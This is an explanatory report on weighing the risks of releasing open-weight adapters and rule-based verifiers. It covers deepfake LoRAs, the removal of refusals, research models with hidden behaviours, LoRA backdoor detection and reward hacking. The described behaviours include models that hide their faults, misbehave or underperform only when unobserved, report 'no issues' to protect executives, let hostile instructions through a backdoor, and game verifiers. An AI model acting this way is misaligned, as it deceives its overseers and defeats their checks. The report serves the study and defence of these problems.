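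The hacking version barely improved and stayed below o3. In emulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching for flaws on a private machine might manage that many attempts, but on a live system they would risk detection.

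Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. They acknowledge that their comparison with other open-weight models is uneven. They retrained only gpt-oss, which makes its lead look larger than it is. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model.

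Another weakness of the comparison with o3 is that the biology tests used a version that doesn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If o3's safeguards work well, attackers can't get that much, and the comparison understates the risk that an equally capable open model adds. The baseline should include a closed model's capabilities only to the extent that the person named in the first step can misuse them.

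### Later tests, and tools for smaller labs

Several groups have extended this approach. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduces a framework for testing whether biological models trained without dangerous material stay safe after malicious fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed its Inkling model. The company asks both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and aims to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports.

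Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend both worst-case retraining and comparison with existing tools. They criticize most evaluations for still not making this comparison systematically. They also want developers to test again after any material change, such as new training data or a new ability to use tools. They recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for a model that surpasses the best closed models, but only a simplified evaluation for one well below the frontier. An 8-billion-parameter model with a mathematics adapter is well below the frontier, so the lab can evaluate it without a budget like OpenAI's.

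*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes free software that can help with this estimate. The software compares a model with and without its safeguards, and scores each version on "effective dangerous capabilities". The score is the share of hazardous questions the model answers correctly, multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. For example, if a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, and complies with 10% of requests with its safeguards on and 90% with them off, its score rises from 0.07 to 0.63, a gap of 0.56. In FAR.AI's tests on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap widened as the models grew.

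The toolkit uses small datasets and only two ways of removing safeguards, so a release that scores low could still be dangerous. A high score doesn't show that the release adds risk, because an equally capable model without safeguards may already be free to download.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. The lab wants to know how many extra exams students would cheat in each year if it published the adapter. It multiplies six quantities:

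$$H = N \times m \times u \times (1 - s) \times (1 - d) \times h$$

Suppose $N$ people are likely to use the adapter, and a share $m$ of them would cheat with it. A share $u$ of those cheaters could not have made the adapter themselves. A share $s$ of these would otherwise have used something just as good. Existing defences stop a share $d$ of the rest, and each remaining person cheats in $h$ exams a year.

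Suppose 20,000 people use the adapter and 1% of them, or 200, want to cheat in exams. Reproducing the adapter would take $300 of rented computing and some skill in training models, and the lab guesses that 90% of the 200, or 180, couldn't do it. Without the release, 80% of those 180 would have used another offline maths model, which leaves 36. Exam software stops half of them, and the remaining 18 each cheat in three exams a year, so the release adds 54 dishonest results a year.

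The estimate of 54 excludes the 20 people who could have made the adapter themselves, because the lab assumes they would have done so. The release still saves them $300 each, or $6,000 in total, and some might not have bothered without the free download, so the estimate is a little low.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Extra exams per year |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
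| Reproduction costs $30,000 and 99% of the cheats couldn't do it | 59 |
| Most of the cheats can train models; only 10% couldn't do it | 6 |
| 95% have an equally good substitute | 14 |
| Nobody has an equally good substitute | 270 |

Making the adapter a hundred times more expensive to reproduce hardly changes the answer, because most of these students lacked the skill to make it. The availability of substitutes matters much more. The lab can learn something about substitutes by running the past papers on rival models, and should do so before refining the cost estimate.

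The calculation is less reliable for rare, severe harms. For a biological weapon, $m$ would be little more than a guess, and a single success could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Wallace and colleagues measured the model's capabilities and did not try to count attackers.

### "Anyone could make it for a few hundred dollars"

Publishers can often say this truthfully. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, training the lab's 36 SAEs would take 432 hours and cost about $860 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, which a capable attacker could easily afford.

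But a low reproduction cost matters only to people who know how to reproduce the adapter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction about safeguards, noting that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them, while highly motivated attackers remain a concern. One skilled person can train a deepfake adapter that many others then use. In the invented example, the adapter costs only $300 to reproduce, yet 90% of the students who want to cheat couldn't have made it.

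Holding a file back often only delays the harm, because somebody else will soon release an equivalent. The delay is still useful if someone will use it to strengthen defences. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Nobody is likely to redesign maths exams because of this adapter, so the lab would gain little by waiting.

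### "Worse things are already out there"

A lab prevents very little misuse by withholding a file if an equally good one is already free to download. Casper and colleagues point out that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Another such model of the same quality, aimed at the same people, would add little misuse risk.

This reasoning causes trouble when every publisher uses it, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each new model is 3% more capable than the best one available, and each publisher decides that 3% is negligible. After 20 releases, the best model is about 80% more capable than at the start, although nobody approved a large increase.

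Wallace and colleagues caution that publishers using their method should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump. Tse and colleagues also recommend reviewing the cumulative trend. A lab can do this with little effort by comparing its file with what was available a year ago as well as last week, and by setting a capability level at which it would not publish, whatever others had done.

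Anyone estimating the added risk also has to check that the existing file is equivalent to the one being released. Two models with the same test score may differ in how easy they are to run or how often they make things up, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out such differences. A well-documented adapter that loads with one line of code could attract people who had given up on a slightly better one with no instructions.

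### How papers answer the question

Most academic groups that publish SAEs don't write a risk assessment of this kind. Those submitting to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, do fill in its paper checklist, which has questions about the work's broader impacts and the safeguards they have put in place for releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse". They can answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification.

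Two SAE papers from 2026 answer "not applicable" to both questions. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some parameters frozen at random values did nearly as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. On safeguards, they write that their SAEs and evaluation code "pose no meaningful misuse risk". Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a new kind of SAE in which each feature can cover several directions. They justify their answer by writing, "Our model is not high risk of misuse." These answers show how little the form requires, though two papers are too few to show what the whole field does.

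A reviewer cannot check either justification, because neither identifies who might misuse the files or what that person could do without them. Both answers may well be right, since the checklist gives language models and image generators as examples of high-risk releases, and an SAE for a model that anyone can already download is very different from those.

The invented lab could give a better answer for its adapter without writing much more: "A student could use this adapter to cheat in an offline exam. Other maths models already run on a laptop, so we expect ours to add little risk. We compared it with two of them on past exam papers, but we don't know how many students would use it to cheat."

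## Assessing an adapter before release

The lab's adapter is an easy case because a student who uses it to cheat in a maths exam does limited harm. Other adapters are harder to assess because a LoRA that makes a model lie can have exactly the same size and format as one that improves its algebra. The publisher therefore has to start with what training changed, which for most adapters is one of four things.

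- A skill or a style, such as solving equations or writing in legal English. The publisher asks who could misuse it, and how much better the adapted model is than the tools those people already have.
- A real person's likeness. An image generator learns to draw one particular woman, or a text model learns to write like one particular columnist. The main question is whether that person agreed.
- A model's refusals. The publisher asks what the base model can do once it stops declining requests, and whether people can already download a version that doesn't decline them.
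- A deliberate flaw, which researchers add so that they can study it. The publisher asks whether other researchers need the file itself, and what would happen if someone used it as an ordinary adapter.

Some adapters raise several of these questions. For example, an adapter trained on a single novelist's books changes the model's style and also imitates a person.

### Adapters that imitate real people

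The best evidence on what people do with published adapters concerns deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image generators fine-tuned to depict a real person. They relied on the names, tags, descriptions and download counts that the sites publish, and generated no images because they didn't want to add to the supply of deepfakes.

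On Civitai, uploaders can tag a file "Celebrity". By December 2024 about 35,000 files had this tag, and people had downloaded them about 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. About 80% of the files were LoRAs, and uploaders had also tagged 14.5% of them "sexy". Not all the subjects were celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 files had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

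About 2,800 users had uploaded these files. Nearly half had shared only one, and one user had shared 975. Tips in the site's own currency totaled roughly $1,500, so few users can have uploaded them for the money.

Uploaders choose their own tags, so a count of tags can miss files or include the wrong ones. From both sites, Hawkins and colleagues collected variants whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of open image models. They dropped rarely downloaded files and plain copies of the base models, then labelled the remaining 15,349 variants by hand, using each one's name and description and searching the web for any names they found. About 2,080 were deepfakes, and 96% of these depicted women. On Civitai, people had downloaded the deepfakes of women about 1.46 million times and those of men about 24,000 times.

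The table shows how many of the variants were deepfakes on each site.

| Base model family | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The comparison between sites is rough, since the Civitai sample contains only LoRAs. The difference between the model families is more interesting. Flux came out in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" files to Civitai jumped that month. In the Civitai sample for December, 44% of the Flux LoRAs were deepfakes. The release of a better base model seems to have led to many more of these adapters.

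The study leaves out everything that people made at home or shared privately, and it may count some files twice, because 716 variants seemed to be on both sites. It also can't show how many images people generated, or how many of those were sexual.

Both sites had rules on depicting real people at the time. Hugging Face's content policy required uploaders to have the explicit consent of anyone they represented. The researchers found no mention of consent in any model card they examined, yet the site hosted almost 200 of the deepfake variants. Civitai prohibited showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context", but its policy dealt with what visitors could see on the site, such as sample images, so an uploader who chose modest samples could share a model clearly meant for sexual images.

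Hawkins and colleagues write in their abstract that the deepfake models violate the hosts' terms, but their own reading of Civitai's policy suggests that many did not strictly violate it. (Civitai tightened its rules on real people in 2025.) Civitai's ban on photorealistic models of minors seems to have worked better. The researchers found none, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended for child sexual abuse material.

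Hosts typically rely on model cards, tags, user reports and inspection of outputs, according to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026). Uploaders write the cards and choose the tags, so they can mislead moderators. The paper's method instead tries to infer an image adapter's purpose from its weights, which lets a moderator check a suspicious file without generating illegal images.

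### Why people download what they could make

Making a deepfake adapter takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to the tutorials and model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues read. A publisher might therefore conclude that releasing one more adds almost no risk.

The download figures suggest otherwise. On average, people downloaded each "Celebrity" file about 430 times. Twenty photographs of a film star are easy to find, but the downloaders preferred a file that somebody else had made, tested and listed under the star's name. Some would have trained their own if they'd had to, but even if that was true of 90% of the downloads, the other 10% would come to about 1.5 million.

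As with the exam adapter, the added risk depends partly on whether substitutes exist. Other adapters depicting a film star probably already exist, but one depicting somebody with a few thousand followers may be the only one. A new adapter can therefore add more risk for an obscure person than for a famous one.

The publisher should consider how much the adapter costs to make, how many people will come across the file, and how much work it will save them. If the adapter imitates a real person who hasn't agreed to it, the publisher can keep it private without considering these questions.

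### Adapters that weaken refusals

Developers train most chat models to refuse some dangerous requests, and other people then publish versions that don't refuse. Another such version of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would add little risk because so many are already available, but the first good one for a much more capable model could add a lot, even if experts could easily make their own.

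Light fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when every training example is harmless, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. The lab therefore can't assume that its mathematics adapter has left refusals unchanged. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which a fine-tuned model starts refusing harmless requests.

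Accidental changes to a model's refusals matter most to ordinary users. A determined attacker could have removed the base model's refusals anyway, but a teacher who loads the adapter so the model will do algebra better in class has no reason to suspect that it will now answer questions it used to decline.

### Adapters that researchers train to misbehave

To check whether a safety test works, researchers need a model with a known fault. They often make one by training an adapter, and then have to decide whether to publish the adapter.

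Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) published the LoRA adapters they used in *AuditBench* to give each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Some are almost comic, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, but others are more serious. One group of models subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another slips weaknesses into the reward functions it writes for training other models.

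They published because earlier work had produced only a handful of such models, too few to compare auditing tools properly. They built an AI agent that questions a model and guesses its hidden behaviour, and gave it a different tool in each round of tests. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With the best tool, which uses another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, it succeeded in 58%. But on the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so testing only on the easier models would have overstated how much the tools help.

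Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) did not release the adapters from *Follow the Norm*. They trained three open-weight models on examples of people breaking fairness norms, then gave them moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, an adapted Llama model had to report on a case in which executives had intervened improperly. It chose to state that the investigation had found no issues, explaining that this would protect the company's reputation. The unmodified model chose to reveal what had happened.

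Nguyen and colleagues cite dual use as their reason for releasing neither the adapters nor the fine-tuned weights, since someone could use the same approach to make models deceive or manipulate people. They published their code, however, and acknowledge that the technique is already widely accessible. They also found that instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before a conversation, could produce similar behaviour without any adapter.

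Withholding the files therefore did little to stop a skilled attacker, but it did deny everyone else a ready-made dishonest model. Other researchers lost very little, since they can run the published code on part of a single data-centre chip, so the decision seems reasonable. Withholding the *AuditBench* models would have been a mistake, because they were meant to give different teams the same models to test, and because someone who wants slanted policy advice can get it more easily by telling an ordinary model to provide it.

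A publisher can make flawed adapters more useful by releasing matching clean ones. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five pairs of adapters for Qwen3-8B. In each pair, one adapter misbehaves only when the system prompt suggests that nobody is watching closely. One of the five completes between 25% and 60% of a list of tasks and then stops. Its partner was trained on the same prompts, but with well-behaved answers. Researchers who test a detector on both adapters will notice if it flags everything.

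An adapter that misbehaves only under certain conditions is also easy to mistake for a normal one, and somebody may copy it to another page without the README. The publisher should repeat the README's warning in the file name and metadata, although people can remove it from there too.

### Backdoors, and how well people can detect them

An adapter can also harm the person who downloads it if its maker has planted a backdoor that activates only in response to a cue, called a trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters that screen messages for hostile instructions before another AI system reads them. The backdoored adapters let hostile messages through when the trigger was present. On ordinary test messages they were about as accurate as clean adapters, at around 95%, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the backdoor.

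There are two main ways to look for a backdoor. A behavioural test runs the adapter and examines what it does, while a weight scan examines the numbers in the file without running it.

Lelle's behavioural test puts each of about 20 phrases in front of hostile messages and records how often each phrase gets them past the screen. If $r_p$ is the success rate for phrase $p$ and there are $m$ phrases, the test calculates

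$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

Suppose 19 phrases each get 2% of hostile messages through and one gets 60% through. The average is 4.9%, so the gap between the highest rate and the average is 55.1 percentage points, which suggests that the adapter is reacting to something in that one phrase. Lelle's clean adapters all had gaps of less than three points. The average success rate is a second measure, and it detects backdoors that respond to many of the phrases.

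Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, studied backdoors that made a model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A script ran the base model and the fine-tuned one on six coding tasks, then listed the words and symbols that fine-tuning had made more likely. A language model read this list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and flagged anything relevant to security that the description didn't cover. Bulut also tested whether the same language model could do this review from a one-page summary of the changes in the weights instead of the outputs.

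Two of the methods in the table scan only the adapter's weights. Lelle measured how much the size of the update varied across the adapter's matrices. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated 20 statistics from one layer of each adapter. For each of three model families, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on new adapters.

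| Method | Base model | Backdoored adapters caught | Clean adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, behavioural test with some phrases similar to the trigger | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Lelle, behavioural test with no similar phrases | Same | 25 or 26 of 30, depending on the measure | 0 of 4 |
| Lelle, weight scan | Same | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, weight scan | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters | 50 of 50 in each family | 0 of 50 in each family |
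| Bulut, comparison of outputs | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Bulut, summary of weights | Same | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The perfect scores don't establish that false alarms would be rare in practice. Lelle had only four clean adapters and used them to set the thresholds. Even if four new adapters had produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. With 50 clean adapters, that limit falls to about 6%. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took their clean test adapters from the same kinds of training data as those used to build the classifier, and adapters on a public site are much more varied.

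Weight scans also seem to transfer badly between models. When Lelle tried the scan on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, it scored a backdoored adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues requires a new set of labelled adapters for each model family. The two studies also found different signs of a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoored updates were concentrated in a few directions. In Lelle's adapters, measures of concentration did little better than chance, and the size of the update revealed the backdoor.

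Bulut's weight summary worked well on fully fine-tuned models, where the reviewer caught 40 of 47 backdoors. It probably failed on adapters partly because half of the summary describes a component that these adapters leave unchanged. Bulut cautions that this result applies to one kind of summary, and that other scans may still work.

Behavioural tests have transferred better so far. In a first trial on the 7-billion-parameter model, Lelle's original threshold flagged all six backdoored adapters and passed the clean one. But these tests depend on which phrases the tester thinks of, and the gap measure failed entirely when Lelle used a trigger unlike any phrase in the test. Neither Bulut nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their methods against an attacker who knew about them and was trying to avoid detection.

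A test with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 adapters on a hosting site has a backdoor (an invented figure). Running Bulut's output comparison on 10,000 adapters would catch eight or nine of the ten backdoored ones and wrongly flag about 208 clean ones, so only about 4% of the warnings would be right. A lab that checks one adapter of its own can easily investigate a false alarm.

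### Testing the mathematics adapter

For risky adapters, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends scanning the adapter, signing updates and running safety regression tests, which check whether a change has made a model less safe. The lab can build its own list around these. The results below are invented.

1. Load the adapter on the right base model. The lab downloads both files to a clean computer, checks that they work together, and writes the exact name and version of the base model in the metadata. This is a common source of trouble. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that only six of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed a check against the base model that the researchers had specified. Most of the failures were adapters for some other base model, on which they may have worked perfectly well.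 Others had updates so close to zero that they changed almost nothing, so the lab also confirms that its adapter alters the model's answers.

2. Check that it does what the model card claims. The lab already has marks from the exam papers it used to estimate misuse. It adds some problems that it wrote after training, in case the old papers were in the training data. The adapted model gets 64% on the old papers and 63% on the new problems, so the lab reports both figures.

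3. Compare refusals with and without the adapter. The lab sends both versions the same 200 dangerous requests and 200 harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The base model refuses 188 of the dangerous requests and the adapted model refuses 171, while the harmless ones show no change. The lab didn't intend this, so it adds some examples of refusals to the training data and trains the adapter again. The new version refuses 186. If retraining hadn't helped, the lab could still have published the adapter with the figures on its card, but teachers would have needed a clear warning.

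4. Compare ordinary answers with a written brief. The brief is one sentence: "The adapter should improve mathematical working and end each solution with a line that gives the answer." The lab runs both versions on emails, summaries and short programs, and reads the differences. It finds that the adapted model sometimes ends an email with "Answer:". That is harmless but annoying, and belongs under known limitations.

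5. Look for a backdoor. The lab knows that it didn't plant one, but somebody may have tampered with the mathematics problems it downloaded. It can search them for unusual phrases that keep recurring, which a downloader without the training data can't do. It finds 40 problems set in the same imaginary town, puts the town's name in front of other problems, and sees no change in the answers. It also tries a few dozen unrelated phrases. A weight scan would require a set of clean adapters for the same base model, so the lab leaves that out and says so on the card.

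6. Check for real people. The lab searches the word problems for names and finds only invented shoppers and train passengers. Had it trained the adapter on one teacher's recorded lessons, it would have needed that teacher's agreement.

7. Fix the version. The lab signs the file and publishes its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, so that downloaders can confirm they have the file the lab tested. After the retraining in step 3, the lab had to repeat the earlier steps, because their results applied to a file it was no longer going to publish.

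## Assessing a rule-based verifier before release

The verifier appears to be the safest file in the release because it is only about a page of code and can't solve problems or generate text.

In training, a verifier's score determines what the model learns. Someone who can write a program that recognises success at a task can use it to train a model to succeed more often, without any worked solutions. The lab therefore needs to know what its verifier rewards and how often it is wrong.

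### What the program rewards

Most published verifiers are general-purpose. The lab's program compares two short pieces of text, and a programmer could rewrite it in an afternoon. The same is true of a program that runs unit tests, which are small checks that software gives the expected results. Either program could help someone train a model for a bad purpose, but so could many already online, so by the marginal-risk method, releasing another adds almost no risk.

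A verifier for a hazardous task can add more misuse risk, because it may encode what counts as success. For example, a simulator might score how much damage a series of commands would do to a water-treatment plant. A saboteur may already have a model that can suggest commands, but can't try thousands of them on a real plant without getting caught. With the simulator, the saboteur could test them and get feedback without touching the plant.

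The lab should assess its verifier together with the problems and reference answers it ships with, because the length of the code is a poor guide to the hazard. In the hacking puzzles OpenAI used to test gpt-oss, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, so a single line of code could check the answer, and any danger would lie in the puzzles.

### A drug-discovery score, reversed

The best-known case involves Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company with software that designed possible drug molecules. The software guided its search with a score that rewarded molecules likely to act on a disease and penalised those likely to be toxic. In 2021, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, asked the company to speak at a conference about how people might misuse such technology. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their co-authors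 later wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us."

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes how researchers preparing a talk changed their software's scoring of molecules to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents. The score came from trained models, not hand-written rules, but it did the same job as a verifier.

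Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software but did not show that the particular molecules were toxic.

The team published a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They withheld the details of their method, although the reviewers could see them. Spiez Laboratory checked the text before the team submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. The data were public and the software resembled open-source programs, so the main thing left to protect was probably how to combine them.

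Ekins lists many briefings that followed, including one for White House offices in March 2022 and talks to international bodies that deal with chemical weapons. The team later recommended measures such as waiting lists for access, running models behind a developer-controlled interface, and disclosing possible misuse in papers. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) notes that biosecurity experts also commonly recommend managed access, in which developers control who can use a tool and how. Chemists have also considered restricting the data that models learn from, as in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*.

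Arms-control specialists were less alarmed than some of the headlines. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, call the experiment a wake-up call but point out that the international ban on chemical weapons already covers new chemicals. They also think that known agents would be easier to use than new ones. (One of them was also an author of the original comment.)

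The case is a good reason to withhold a score that contains knowledge about causing harm. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the lab's program, because anyone who reversed the program's score would get a model that is bad at mathematics.

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training with verifiable rewards can also undo a language model's safety training. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes the opposite use, in which a rule-based reward teaches a model to reason about safety before it answers. A program that compares fractions is of little use for either kind of training.

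### How often verifiers are wrong

Every publisher of a verifier has to deal with its errors. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Most errors made by rule-based verifiers for mathematics are false negatives.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* reports tests of three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on one particularly challenging set of problems. On general science questions, one verifier rejected more than half of the correct answers. The verifiers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models can solve problems whose answers are harder to check.

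*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure that is compatible with the 14%. Two language models re-marked about 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected, and both models judged 38.5% of them correct. That is a share of the rejections, whereas the 14% is a share of the correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 800 right. A verifier that rejects 14% of correct answers will reject 112 of these, along with the 200 wrong ones, so 112 of its 312 rejections, or 36%, are mistakes.

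The most common causes Xu and colleagues found were differences in language, such as an answer written in words, followed by formatting and notation. The lab's verifier has trouble with notation. If the reference is "1/2" and the model writes `Answer: \frac{1}{2}`, which is one half in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, the verifier returns 0 because the two texts differ and it can't parse the LaTeX as a number.

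More sophisticated programs have similar faults. Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, can read that fraction, but Xin found that it rejected it when a full stop followed. Both configurations Xin tested did this, and they disagreed with each other on 49.9% of all the rewritten answers.

A false negative can train a model away from a correct response. In the earlier group of eight responses, the two correct ones each got an advantage of +1.73. Suppose one of them contains "1/2" and the other contains the LaTeX version. The lab's verifier accepts only the first, so the mean reward falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.33. The first response now gets +2.65 and the second gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, so training makes the correct LaTeX response less likely. If both correct responses had used LaTeX, all eight would have scored zero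 and the model would have learned nothing from them.

Xu and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale. Early in training, their rule-based verifier found no correct response to 50% of the problems, when the true figure was about 35%.

The lab can also calculate how errors distort the average score. If a share $p$ of responses are correct, $f_+$ is the false-positive rate and $f_-$ is the false-negative rate, then the formula in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) amounts to

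$$\text{average score} = f_+ + Jp, \qquad J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

With 14% false negatives and, say, 1% false positives, $J$ is 0.85. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 52% on average, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 60.5%, so a real improvement of 10 points is measured as 8.5. If $J$ is zero, right and wrong answers are rewarded equally often, and the model can't learn from the rewards which answers are right. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers are rewarded more often than right ones.

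Training can often tolerate many random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, where $J$ is still 0.4. They also report that false positives do more damage than false negatives at the same $J$.

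### Errors that a model can exploit

A model can learn to trigger verifier errors that depend on how it writes its answer, though not errors that occur at random. This is called reward hacking, and it raises the reward without making the model better at the task.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but it stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model started writing Python-like code and making up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with a correct verifier.

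Another faulty verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything, and the model stopped improving. False negatives were less harmful because the models learned to avoid them. For example, when a verifier rejected correct answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

A low error rate before training gives limited reassurance. Egashira and colleagues found that a model could collapse even when it rarely triggered the fault at first. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so someone has to check some of the responses independently.

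Researchers disagree about how much training is to blame for models' tricks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views. One is that models inherit the tricks from the base model and that training copes well with false positives. The other is that training amplifies the tricks. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the field's apparent contradictions to differences in the type of error. That seems right for many of the studies, since reversing rewards at random is a very different experiment from rewarding the word "python".

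An experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the second view good support. The researchers gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones went east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and a simple checker accepted this because every label was right. The researchers then trained two copies of the same model with different checkers. The copy whose checker tested the rule on the original trains listed names more and more often as training went on. The other copy's checker renamed the trains first, which made a list useless, and that copy hardly ever produced one.

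Having a language model judge the answers can reduce false negatives, but it can also introduce new ways to fool the verifier. In one run in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a specially trained judge did better than its original version in tests before training. After about 450 training steps, the model being trained had learned to fool it with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The original judge worked better when it checked only answers that the rules had rejected, raising the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3% and adding about a quarter to the training time. A judge that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was much harder to fool.

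### Licensing the code

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is under Apache 2.0, so the lab could copy its LaTeX reader. Big-Math-RL-Verified, the set of more than 250,000 problems that Xu and colleagues used, is also under Apache 2.0. The lab could also look for code in the verifiers library, the training code for Tülu 3, and Reasoning Gym, which supplied Egashira's sums. It should read the licence in each repository at the version it copies.

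Apache 2.0 suits a verifier better than an adapter. The licence refers to a work's "source form", the form people would prefer for making changes. That is plainly the code for a verifier, but for an adapter it could be the weights, the training data or the program that trained it. Copyright also protects code more clearly than it protects weights.

The duty to mark modified files is also more useful for code than for adapters. A programmer can compare two versions of the verifier and see that someone has loosened the test for equal numbers. Two adapters may differ in all 9.4 million parameters, and a note that someone changed the file doesn't explain what the change did. People who find a notation the verifier wrongly rejects can also send the lab a correction, which is under the same licence by default.

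### Checking the lab's verifier

The lab can check five points before it publishes the verifier. The measurements here are invented, but two of the faults, the unread LaTeX and the blank answer, follow from the program shown earlier.

1. Scope of the task. The lab writes that the program marks short final answers to mathematics problems and ignores the working, so a lucky guess scores 1. That makes it a poor choice for marking students' exams. None of the problems that come with it concern anything hazardous.

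2. Leaked answers. The test folder contains answers to the exam papers that the lab used to assess its adapter. If it published them, other developers might train on them by accident, and the papers would no longer be a fair test. This does seem to happen. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model, given the first 60% of each problem in a well-known test, could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. The lab replaces the exam answers with examples it has made up. It also checks that the training prompts don't include the reference answers.

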